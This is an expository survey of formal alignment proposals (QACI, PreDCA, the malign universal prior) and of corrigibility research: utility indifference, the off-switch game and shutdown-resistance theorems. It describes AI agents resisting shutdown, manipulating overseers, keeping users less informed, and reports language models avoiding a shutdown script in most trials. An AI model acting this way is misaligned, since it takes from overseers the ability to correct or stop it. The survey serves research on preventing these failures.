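The difficult part is finding q and r in a world that consists only of physical states. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a "carver", a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, then returns ways to extract data from the same place in other worlds and to put different data back. If q is a gigabyte of random data, it works like a serial number, because the chance that any other gigabyte matches it is 2^(−8,000,000,000). A rule that contained the whole file could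 return q even from places where it isn't stored, but the rule would be about 8 billion bits long. A rule that reads the right part of a computer's memory should be much shorter.

Many short rules can find q in the actual world and fail in a slightly different one. One rule might read a certain block of memory, while another looks for the block that begins with the same few bytes as q. Both find q, but after the replacement the second finds nothing, or something irrelevant. According to the sketch, a carver would return "garbage" in the immense majority of other worlds, but the rules that work will hopefully produce enough signal to outweigh the noise. This is plausible if the good rules agree and the bad ones give many different answers. If 1 per cent of the total weight gives the same answer and the rest is spread over a million different answers, the shared answer has far more weight than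 any other. But if the calculation averages utility functions instead, a few garbage functions with enormous values could outweigh the rest, so the functions' values would at least need limits.

The user is asked, in effect, which utility function the AI should maximize. She may need more than one interval to answer, so her answer can define a further query that contains her notes. If each interval lasts a day, 36,500 intervals in a row give her a century of thought, and she passes a gigabyte of notes from each interval to the next.

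Leake and Persson give the fullest statement of the proposal in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, which builds up the mathematics from basic definitions. They worked at Orthogonal, a group that studies this approach, and believed that their version filled in most of the critical details. *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of the research, still has a separate heading for locating the files.

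### A theory of an agent inside its world

Christiano's formula and QACI both use a simplicity prior from the theory behind AIXI, which was designed for an agent outside its world. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician associated with MIRI, started by replacing that theory. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe an agent that reasons about a universe that may be running the agent's own program.

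"Infra-Bayesian" describes how the agent handles uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives a coin one probability of landing heads, while an infra-Bayesian agent can believe just that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.7. It ranks actions by their worst case, so it values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.2 and a bet that pays 1 on tails at 0.3. It therefore prefers a certain 0.25 to the bet on heads. This approach suits an agent that is smaller than its world and can't hold a complete hypothesis about it.

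A physicalist hypothesis is a pair (Φ, Θ). Φ is a finite set of possible physical states, which can vary greatly between hypotheses (one might use particles and another fields). Θ is an infra-Bayesian belief about combinations of physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. Intuitively, the universe runs a computation if a different result would have made the physical world different. For example, if 7 × 8 were 54, a working calculator would show 54, so the universe is running that multiplication. The agent's preferences concern which computations the universe runs and what they output, so it has no privileged input channel to tamper with.

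The theory has an awkward consequence called monotonicity, which means that an agent's utility function can never treat a universe as worse merely because it runs an additional computation. If a person's life is a computation, the agent can prefer a happy life to a miserable one but, unlike many people, can't prefer an empty room to a miserable life. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

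### Finding the user and her utility function

Kosoy's alignment protocol is called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI first works out which programs its universe is running. It then looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from running by acting differently. Next it selects the precursors likely to include its user, infers what they want, and chooses the policy that serves them best.

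The protocol scores each candidate utility function U for a program G by

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G's by the standard of U].

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. A utility function gets a high score if it is simple and if few random policies would satisfy it as well as the agent's actual behaviour does.

Suppose a person makes 30 yes-or-no choices, which allows about a billion policies, and a random policy is equally likely to be any of them. A utility function that increases with the number of paperclips takes 12 bits, and only one policy in 2^20 makes at least as many paperclips as hers, so the function scores 2^20/2^12 = 256. The reversed function, which decreases with the number of paperclips, takes 13 bits, and almost every policy does at least as well as hers, so it scores about 0.0001. A function that is high only for the exact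 30 choices she made takes about 30 bits, and only her own policy, one in 2^30, does as well, so it scores about 1.

The protocol can distinguish a person's goals from their opposites because its score is based on the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it seems reasonable. But the protocol can also give a high score to a function that describes a habit rather than a goal. If the person had pressed "yes" 30 times out of boredom, a function that rewards pressing "yes" might take 8 bits and would score 2^22, far more than the paperclip function.

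The definition of the user is less settled. The engineer who started the AI is a precursor, but so are her parents, the workers who made the chips, and perhaps a guard who decided not to cut the power. The classification step has to distinguish between these precursors, and the protocol then has to combine the interests of everyone it keeps. One of Kosoy's main concerns was that the definition of precursors might have major conceptual holes.

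Kosoy later developed PreDCA under the name physicalist superimitation. The AI is supposed to pursue the user's goals more capably than the user can, which copying the user's actions would not achieve. Kosoy has described PreDCA as the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment, and as an informal demonstration of what the theory could do. However, the protocol is a design built on a mathematical theory, and no theorem yet shows that an AI following it would serve its user.

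### Agents inside the simplest hypotheses

A recording alone is not enough to show that the model H will behave like the person outside the recorded period. One objection is that brains are fragile, so a small error in the model would make its behavior very wrong. A possible reply is that this fragility makes the person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model would soon make a false prediction and be ruled out.

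That reply works against models that are wrong by accident. According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the simplicity prior may contain hypotheses that are wrong on purpose. Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings could realize that agents elsewhere make decisions by considering all programs, including the one that describes the beings' universe. They could then write symbols somewhere conspicuous in their universe that match the data those agents have seen so far but change the prediction when something important depends on it.

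Such a hypothesis might be shorter than the true one. Suppose the laws of our universe take 500 bits to describe, and specifying which person in which place made the recording takes another 300. Another universe also has 500-bit laws, but its inhabitants write in a place that takes only 20 bits to specify. They don't know which recording matters, so they divide their efforts among 2^100 candidates, which adds the equivalent of 100 bits. Their hypothesis then takes 620 bits and the true one takes 800, so theirs gets 2^180 times the weight. With other numbers the true hypothesis would get more weight, and nobody knows the real numbers.

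*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a case very close to Christiano's, in which people use the prior to predict what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If the impostors' program dominates, they choose the prediction. In the formula for U, the impostors would imitate the person throughout the recording and take over once the deliberation began, so the AI would maximize a number they had chosen.

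*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the impostors would need enough computing power to understand a predictor that is itself running hypotheses like theirs. The malign prior argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A reply points out that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. The objection is weaker still against a formula that nobody runs, such as Christiano's definition, in which a program's weight depends on its length and not on how long it takes to finish.

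Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, used to reject the argument for a different reason. He held that if correct reasoning leads the prior to give a high probability to being inside a simulation, people should take that probability seriously too, and there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he said he had changed his mind somewhat. His earlier point matters less for these formulas, because a formula meant to denote a person's values should not denote those of beings in another universe, even if it were reasonable to believe that they are simulating her. *Malign Prior Arguments*, by amdemski, lists essays on the subject from 2018 to 2025, including one whose title says that the prior is malign but that this is "not a big deal".

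Kosoy's theory may avoid this problem. The interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) covers malign priors and "bridge rules", which connect a description of the universe to an agent's inputs. In the example above, the 300 bits that locate the recording are a bridge rule, and the impostors win because theirs is so short. A physicalist hypothesis needs no such rule, since the bridge transform finds the agent wherever its program runs. PreDCA is also meant to discard hypotheses in which malign agents could control the AI, before those agents can act. This protection depends on the definition of a precursor, which Kosoy considers a weak point.

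### What the idealized person might do

Even a perfect copy of the right person might reason badly. She has to be capable enough to start a process that improves on her, and nobody knows how capable she must be. She also has to avoid building something dangerous with her unlimited computing power.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that seemingly technical choices involve moral ones. A hungry person thinks less clearly and is less charitable, so a modeller may want to leave hunger out of the model. But people's capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes them care about others. The designer must also choose whose brain to model and how long to run it. The essay warns that each choice could greatly change the final result, and that an AI optimizing a slightly wrong utility function might end up far from the right one. Cross and colleagues' theorems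 support the second warning.

Defenders of the approach reply that the deliberator can correct many of these choices herself. She can start without a full theory of value as long as she understands enough to know which mistakes to look for, and a designer can let her think until her conclusions stop changing. This works only if reasonable starting points lead to similar conclusions. If two equally careful versions of the same person would settle on different values, there is no further fact about which of them is right, and the choice of environment determines which values the formula denotes.

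A proposal called MetaEthical.AI leaves less to the deliberator. It tries to identify the part of a person's decision-making that she uses to decide what to value, and to work out what follows from it. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a questioner preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on the nature of ethics. MetaEthical.AI could fail if its theory of ethics is wrong. Christiano's design relies on the deliberator to find a good theory, and could fail if that never happens.

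The deliberator's ability to model the AI also creates risks. U can depend on the AI's behaviour only if she considers that behaviour, but an AI that knows this might look for actions that make her choose a U that is easy to maximize. She could refuse to model the AI until she knows how to do so safely, but she would then have to solve much of the alignment problem alone. *an argument against indirect normativity* announced another objection without stating it, and reported that Christiano agreed it was serious. A reply there warned that a distant agent could take control of an AI by blackmail if its designers had not prepared for this, and that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable arrangement in which blackmail fails. The reply applied this to a wide range of AI designs, so the weakness is not specific to indirect normativity.

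### Installing the formula

Even with a perfect formula, developers would need an AI that pursued it. Present methods train a network by scoring its behaviour, but nobody can compute the formula's value to use as the score. Developers could use an estimate of that value instead, but the estimate would be a proxy, and the trained network might not adopt even that as its goal.

A developer could instead give a language model the definition and tell the model to act on it. Whether the model did so would depend on how it was trained to treat instructions, which is the problem the formula was supposed to solve. The proposals require a program that accepts any mathematically defined goal and pursues it competently. AIXI with a utility function in place of its reward would be such a program, but nobody knows how to build a practical one.

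A practical maximizer would also work with approximations to U, and the definition does not specify which approximations are acceptable. Unlike the error in the prime number theorem's estimates, the error in a guess about centuries of thought is not bounded by any theorem. An AI with a poor guess might try to improve it by turning as much of the world as possible into computers. A good estimate of U would count against this plan, since the deliberator would presumably object, but the AI would need that estimate before it started.

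### The four tests

Christiano's formula would have *fixed terms* once someone chose the universal machine, the recording and the imaginary environment, and much the same is true of QACI. Such a formula goes further than an assistance game because it defines the person's values as well as the machine's task. PreDCA is further from having fixed terms because its definitions of a precursor and a user are still provisional.

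Two people who accept the definition of U could in principle check a proof that one action gives a higher U than another, but not whether U is what the person wants. The deliberation is supposed to define the answer, so there is nothing outside it to compare U with. The person's present opinion cannot serve as the standard, because the deliberation is meant to improve on it. Researchers could test versions of the definitions in small artificial worlds, for example by checking whether a carver finds the right file after someone changes it. Success would be some evidence that the method works, though impostors would be unlikely to appear in a world simple enough to test.

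Doing nothing would not automatically maximize U. However, the formula leaves most of the difficulty to the simulated person, and if she fails and outputs the same number whatever the AI does, every action maximizes U.

These formulas are less relevant to current systems than any other attempt so far, because developers have no way to make a trained network pursue one. They may be more useful for finding problems that are hard to see in vaguer proposals. For example, the malign-prior argument applies to any predictor that weighs all programs by length, and people could examine it closely because Christiano had defined exactly what such a predictor should do.

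## The shutdown problem and the off-switch game

The formulas in the previous section have to be right before anyone gives them to a powerful AI. Designers who expect to make mistakes will want to be able to switch the AI off and try again. But almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to prevent this, since it usually achieves less when it is off. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

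Two early research efforts stated this worry mathematically. Researchers at MIRI and Oxford tried to adjust an agent's payoffs so that it would be indifferent to whether anyone switched it off. The Berkeley group behind assistance games made the agent uncertain about what the person wants, so that the person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

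*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems.

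They studied a shutdown button as a small test case, and did not expect anyone to install one in this form. Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes normal operation and may contain mistakes, and U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

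1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it a reason to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deceiving people or blocking the button would still gain by changing the programmers' minds, so it would look for ways of doing so that the definition of deception had missed. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for such loopholes, even if the search is likely to fail.

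### Why the simplest combination fails

The simplest U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent can leave the button alone, lower the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or raise it to 90 per cent. Interfering in either direction takes effort, which reduces the value of normal operation to 9. The agent's expected utility then depends on how much U_S awards for shutting down:

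| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent obstructs the programmers if shutdown is worth 3 and tries to get itself switched off if shutdown is worth 20. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent will take any given costly action that lowers the chance of the shutdown button being pressed if the value of shutdown is low enough, and any that raises the chance if the value is high enough. An agent that wanted the button pressed but couldn't reach it might do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it.

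A shutdown value of 10 works in the table only while normal operation is also worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of normal operation to 30, it expects 20 from leaving the button alone and 27.1 from obstructing a press. The shutdown value therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong, a co-author of "Corrigibility", had already proposed a way to do this. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that would be worse off if blown up has a reason to seize the explosives first. If it values being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, seizing them only adds a step that could go wrong. The designers could arrange this without understanding the AI's goals, but they would need to be able to edit its utility function.

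In the three-step model, the agent receives a compensation payment f whenever somebody presses the button. For each first action a, the payment is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, f is 7. With a probability p of a press, the agent expects

(1 − p)·10 + p·(3 + 7) = 10,

whatever p is. It therefore has nothing to gain by making a press more or less likely, and won't pay anything to do so. After the lottery win the payment rises to 27, and the agent is still indifferent.

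The added utility does not weaken the agent's reason to shut down, because the agent receives it however it responds to the button press. If U_S gives 3 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on, and the added utility is 7, the totals are 10 and 7, so the agent shuts down. Before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximizes U_N and believes that nobody will press it.

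### What an indifferent agent still gets wrong

That last property causes the agent to neglect the button. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If the software obeys shutdown commands, normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3. Leaving that feature out saves a little time, so normal operation is worth 10.01, but the machines keep running after a press, which is worth −1,000 under U_S. The compensating term for the second design is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, which raises the value of a press to 10.01. The agent leaves the feature out because it then gets 10.01 instead of 10, whether or not the button is pressed.

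Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however great the damage, so the fourth requirement fails completely. They also found that the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer before a press can't spend any resources on what happens afterward. If it should spend some, the designers have to decide how much. "Whatever it takes" is a bad answer, because the agent might use up enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

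A second failure is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5, but it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press would be 10, and the payment would make a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. It would also remove an arm that someone else had built to press the button after heads, which violates the second requirement. In a more realistic setting, an agent might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment so that people would shut it down.

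A different payment can fix this second failure. In a later note, *indifference utility functions*, Armstrong assumed that a press occasionally has no effect, and compared worlds where it works with worlds where it fails:

C = E[U_N | press, no effect] − E[U_S | press, takes effect].

If the arm presses the button after tails and the press fails, U_N gives 0. The compensating term therefore sets the value of a successful press to 0 as well, and the arm's expected value is 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5, the same as watching. But U_S still cancels out of the agent's first choice, so the agent still won't spend resources on machinery that obeys shutdown commands.

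The agent also now plans as if a press would never take effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and treat it as a separate goal from removing the motive to manipulate an event. It can be useful, but it can also make the agent plan badly. For example, an agent that knows its operators will shut it down at noon would still start a two-hour job at 11:55 and leave it unfinished. According to Soares and colleagues, the version Armstrong published in 2015 avoids the machinery failure but still makes the agent act as if it had incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

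U_S is also hard to write. An agent constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped every machine at once, but dismantling everything safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later strengthened the case for pessimism with a proposition that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of problems where the agent can tamper with its reward.

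### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game, in which the robot's payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to the person, instead of compensating the robot when the switch is pressed. The robot has one possible action, worth U to her, and being off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off.

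If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's three options are then worth

- E[U] for acting at once,
- 0 for switching itself off, and
- E[max(U, 0)] for waiting.

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

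For example, suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6·2 − 0.4·1 = 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.6·2 + 0.4·0 = 1.2, because the human prevents the loss. The robot still prefers to wait when it is 99 per cent sure the action is good, although the gain is then only 0.01. It benefits from her decision as anyone benefits from free information before making a choice.

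The argument works only if her decision is connected to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 0.8, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the indifference results of Soares and colleagues as analogous to this case, in which a press gives no information about whether the action was good.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI might still not defer. The AI might not value learning, since the theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and agents that follow some other decision rules can rationally decline to learn. Or it might value learning but doubt that the person's choice would reveal her actual preferences.

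### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

1.2(1 − p) − 0.4p = 1.2 − 1.6p.

This is more than 0.8 only while p is below 0.25. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the robot bypasses the switch and acts because it believes this is better for her.

The limit on the person's error rate, p, falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. Let G be the expected gain from cases where the action is good, here 1.2, and L the expected loss from cases where it is bad, here 0.4. If G is larger than L, the robot waits only while p < L/(G + L). If the robot thinks the action has a 90 per cent chance of being good, the limit is about 5 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 0.5 per cent. A robot that is certain the action is good waits only for a person who never errs.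 Deference therefore tends to weaken as the robot learns, which is safe only if what it has learned is true.

Her two kinds of error also affect the robot's decision differently. If she stops a good action with probability q and allows a bad one with probability r, the robot in the example waits only while 3q + r < 1. It would defer to a person who allowed nine in ten bad actions, as long as she stopped fewer than one good action in thirty. But if she stopped more than a third of good actions, it would not wait for her even if she caught every bad one. So a robot of this kind tolerates a careless supervisor much better than an overcautious one, at least when it expects its plans to be good.

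Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human is Boltzmann-rational, instead of giving her a fixed error rate. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), and a larger β makes her less reliable. With β = 1 in the example, she wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 27 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth about 0.95, so the robot still defers. They also describe a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the child is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Hutter co-wrote, extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

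A designer could try to protect the switch by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, because it got worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grew with the number of available actions. They acknowledged that in their model the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather information, and then decide for itself.

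### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's probabilities for U are sensible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when a programmer makes an error in them. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.

In Carey's cases, the person's preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe option is worth 1 to her, and a risky option is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. She can advise the robot, but the robot decides. In 10 per cent of games, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it value the risky option at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the robot takes the risky option regardless of what she tells it about θ. In 5 per cent of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so she loses 50. Those games subtract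 2.5 from her average and the other 95 per cent add at most 1.9, so she loses on average whatever she does.

Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot believes that continuing is good under both values of θ and so can only interpret the order as a mistake on her part.

Carey then tried several repairs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Result for the person |
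|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | Loses on average |
| Shutdown hard-coded | Shuts down | Gains 0.9 on average |
| Shutdown hard-coded, with a way round the button | Avoids the button | Loses on average |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the correct robot | Gains nothing |
| Shutdown pays what the robot expects from carrying on once it reaches the button | Depends on whether avoiding the button has a small cost or a small benefit | Gains or loses accordingly |

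The last row is a simple version of utility indifference. It works if the robot would lose slightly more than it gains by avoiding the button, but the robot might instead find a use for the button's parts. Carey considered keeping the robot exactly indifferent at every moment, but then the theory often doesn't determine what it will do. Requiring it to defer to the person whenever it is indifferent would make it defer whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

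One existing proposal has the robot check its model first by obeying for a trial period, and keep deferring if it predicts the person's choices badly. Carey describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly during the trial, then takes the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

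Defenders of the game can fairly reply that these robots are badly built, and that a robot with a broad enough range of hypotheses would take her order seriously. Carey answers that people mainly need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. Careful reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real designers will use shortcuts, and some will contain errors. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that designers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system was faulty. The rest of the system would still need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, which brings back the problem that Soares and colleagues could not solve.

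### When the person and the machine see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a piece of code that is compatible with only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

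| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she refuses when she has version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees when she has version 2.0, where the average is 2. The overall average payoff is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 immediately and waits only when it has code for 2.0. When it waits, she can infer that it has code for 2.0, and she agrees only if she has that version. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking permission, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

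Waiting works as a signal here because the assistant has no other way to communicate. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the pair would average 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. If the assistant knows everything she knows, never deferring is also optimal.

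Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In one variant, the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person sees only the first digit, the best assistant always asks, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole version number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Giving the assistant one more possible message can also change it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If she ignores what she could infer from the assistant's behaviour, more information can lower her payoff, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

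Garber and colleagues argue that this behavior can be bad even though the assistant is maximizing her payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Carey's cases give another reason, since an assistant with a faulty payoff function would also have good arguments for not asking. The examples are small, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice. They also assume that there is a single round and that answering doesn't reduce the payoff.

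### Which kind of button to want

Unlike the off-switch game, utility indifference needs no model of the person and works on any U_N, however mistaken, but it gives the agent no reason to care whether the button works. A robot in the off-switch game has such a reason. In the example with +2 and −1, the person's judgement adds 0.4 to the robot's expected utility, so the robot would give up as much as 0.4 to repair a broken switch.

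But the off-switch game requires a robot that is already trying to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building one is a difficult open problem. The robot also loses its reason to keep the switch if it becomes confident and wrong, which is when the person needs the switch most. Soares and colleagues had anticipated this, imagining an AI that is told to maximize people's internal satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people.

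The 2015 problem seems the better target for a last resort, because it assumes the machine's goal is wrong. The off-switch game better describes ordinary work with a machine that is mostly right, where asking at the right moment matters more than emergency shutdown. Later models combine the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game in which the robot can block a shutdown, cause one or defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. Its AI has an incentive to allow oversight because of the rewards it learns from, not because a designer built in uncertainty.

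### The four tests

The off-switch game is defined exactly, so two people given the same probabilities and error rates will calculate the same choice. The five requirements are less exact because "prevent" and "cause" are not fully defined. Soares and colleagues proved their theorems about actions that sacrifice some U_N to change the chance of a press. They noted that this category misses some manipulative actions and includes some innocent ones. For example, an agent that takes extra care to build an obedient subagent may reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely.

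Anyone can check the answers to the narrower questions, and the coin-and-arm example is as easy to verify as a counterexample in arithmetic. Judging a proposed solution to the whole 2015 problem would be harder, because the fourth requirement doesn't specify how much an agent must do to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Two people could agree on every calculation and still disagree about whether the agent devotes enough resources to it.

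Trivial solutions are easy to find and fairly easy to exclude. An agent that values every outcome equally has no reason to touch its button, but the fifth requirement rules it out. The indifferent agent is a subtler case because it builds the arm even though it never gives anything up to change the chance of a press. In the off-switch game, a robot that knows almost nothing about the person's wishes defers readily but is nearly useless, so one has to measure the value it produces as well as its deference.

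The relevance of this work to real systems is uncertain, although researchers have now tested language models for resistance to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Asking the models to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

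Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since the task involved no serious harm and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. It is also weak evidence for the formal models. An agent with a fixed U_N and a reason to avoid the button would keep that reason after someone explained the shutdown more clearly. A robot in an assistance game would treat the explanation as evidence about what the user wants, which is closer to how o3 and GPT-5 behaved. But a model that follows its clearest instruction would behave the same way. The off-switch game predicts more specifically that a model will defer less as it becomes surer of its task and less sure of the user's judgement. Researchers could test this by varying the two separately.

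## Later specifications of corrigible agents

Soares and colleagues proved their results for agents that maximize expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that agents meeting much weaker conditions also interfere with the shutdown button, so building another kind of agent is not an easy way around the problem. He then proposed a design that drops the condition that seemed safest to give up.

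### Which ordinary preferences lead to interference

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, for example by lowering it from 50 per cent to 10 or raising it to 90. If the agent meets six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers what follows if nobody presses the button, and to cause one when it prefers what follows a press.

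| Condition | What it requires | What dropping it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | Armstrong's compensated agents drop it, with the failures described earlier |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice and values its present actions accordingly | It can't think one step ahead |
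| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, only what happens | Designers must train an aversion to manipulation |
| Indifference to shifts between equals | Moving probability between two lotteries it values equally makes no difference | No obvious gain in safety |
| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | No obvious gain in safety |
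| Better chances | If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X in place of Y | It can't act sensibly under uncertainty |

In outline, the proof defines U as what the agent expects if nobody presses the button and P as what it expects if somebody does. The agent doesn't care about the attempt itself, so U is equally good after all three actions, and so is P. Leaving the button alone gives it an equal chance of U and P, while trying to prevent a press gives it a 90 per cent chance of U. If it prefers U, the better-chances condition makes prevention its first choice.

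This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between U and P. Thornley's second theorem shows that such cases are rare for a useful agent whose preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A small improvement to one option breaks exact indifference, so someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a penny. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of a given length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long life to 3 in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one.

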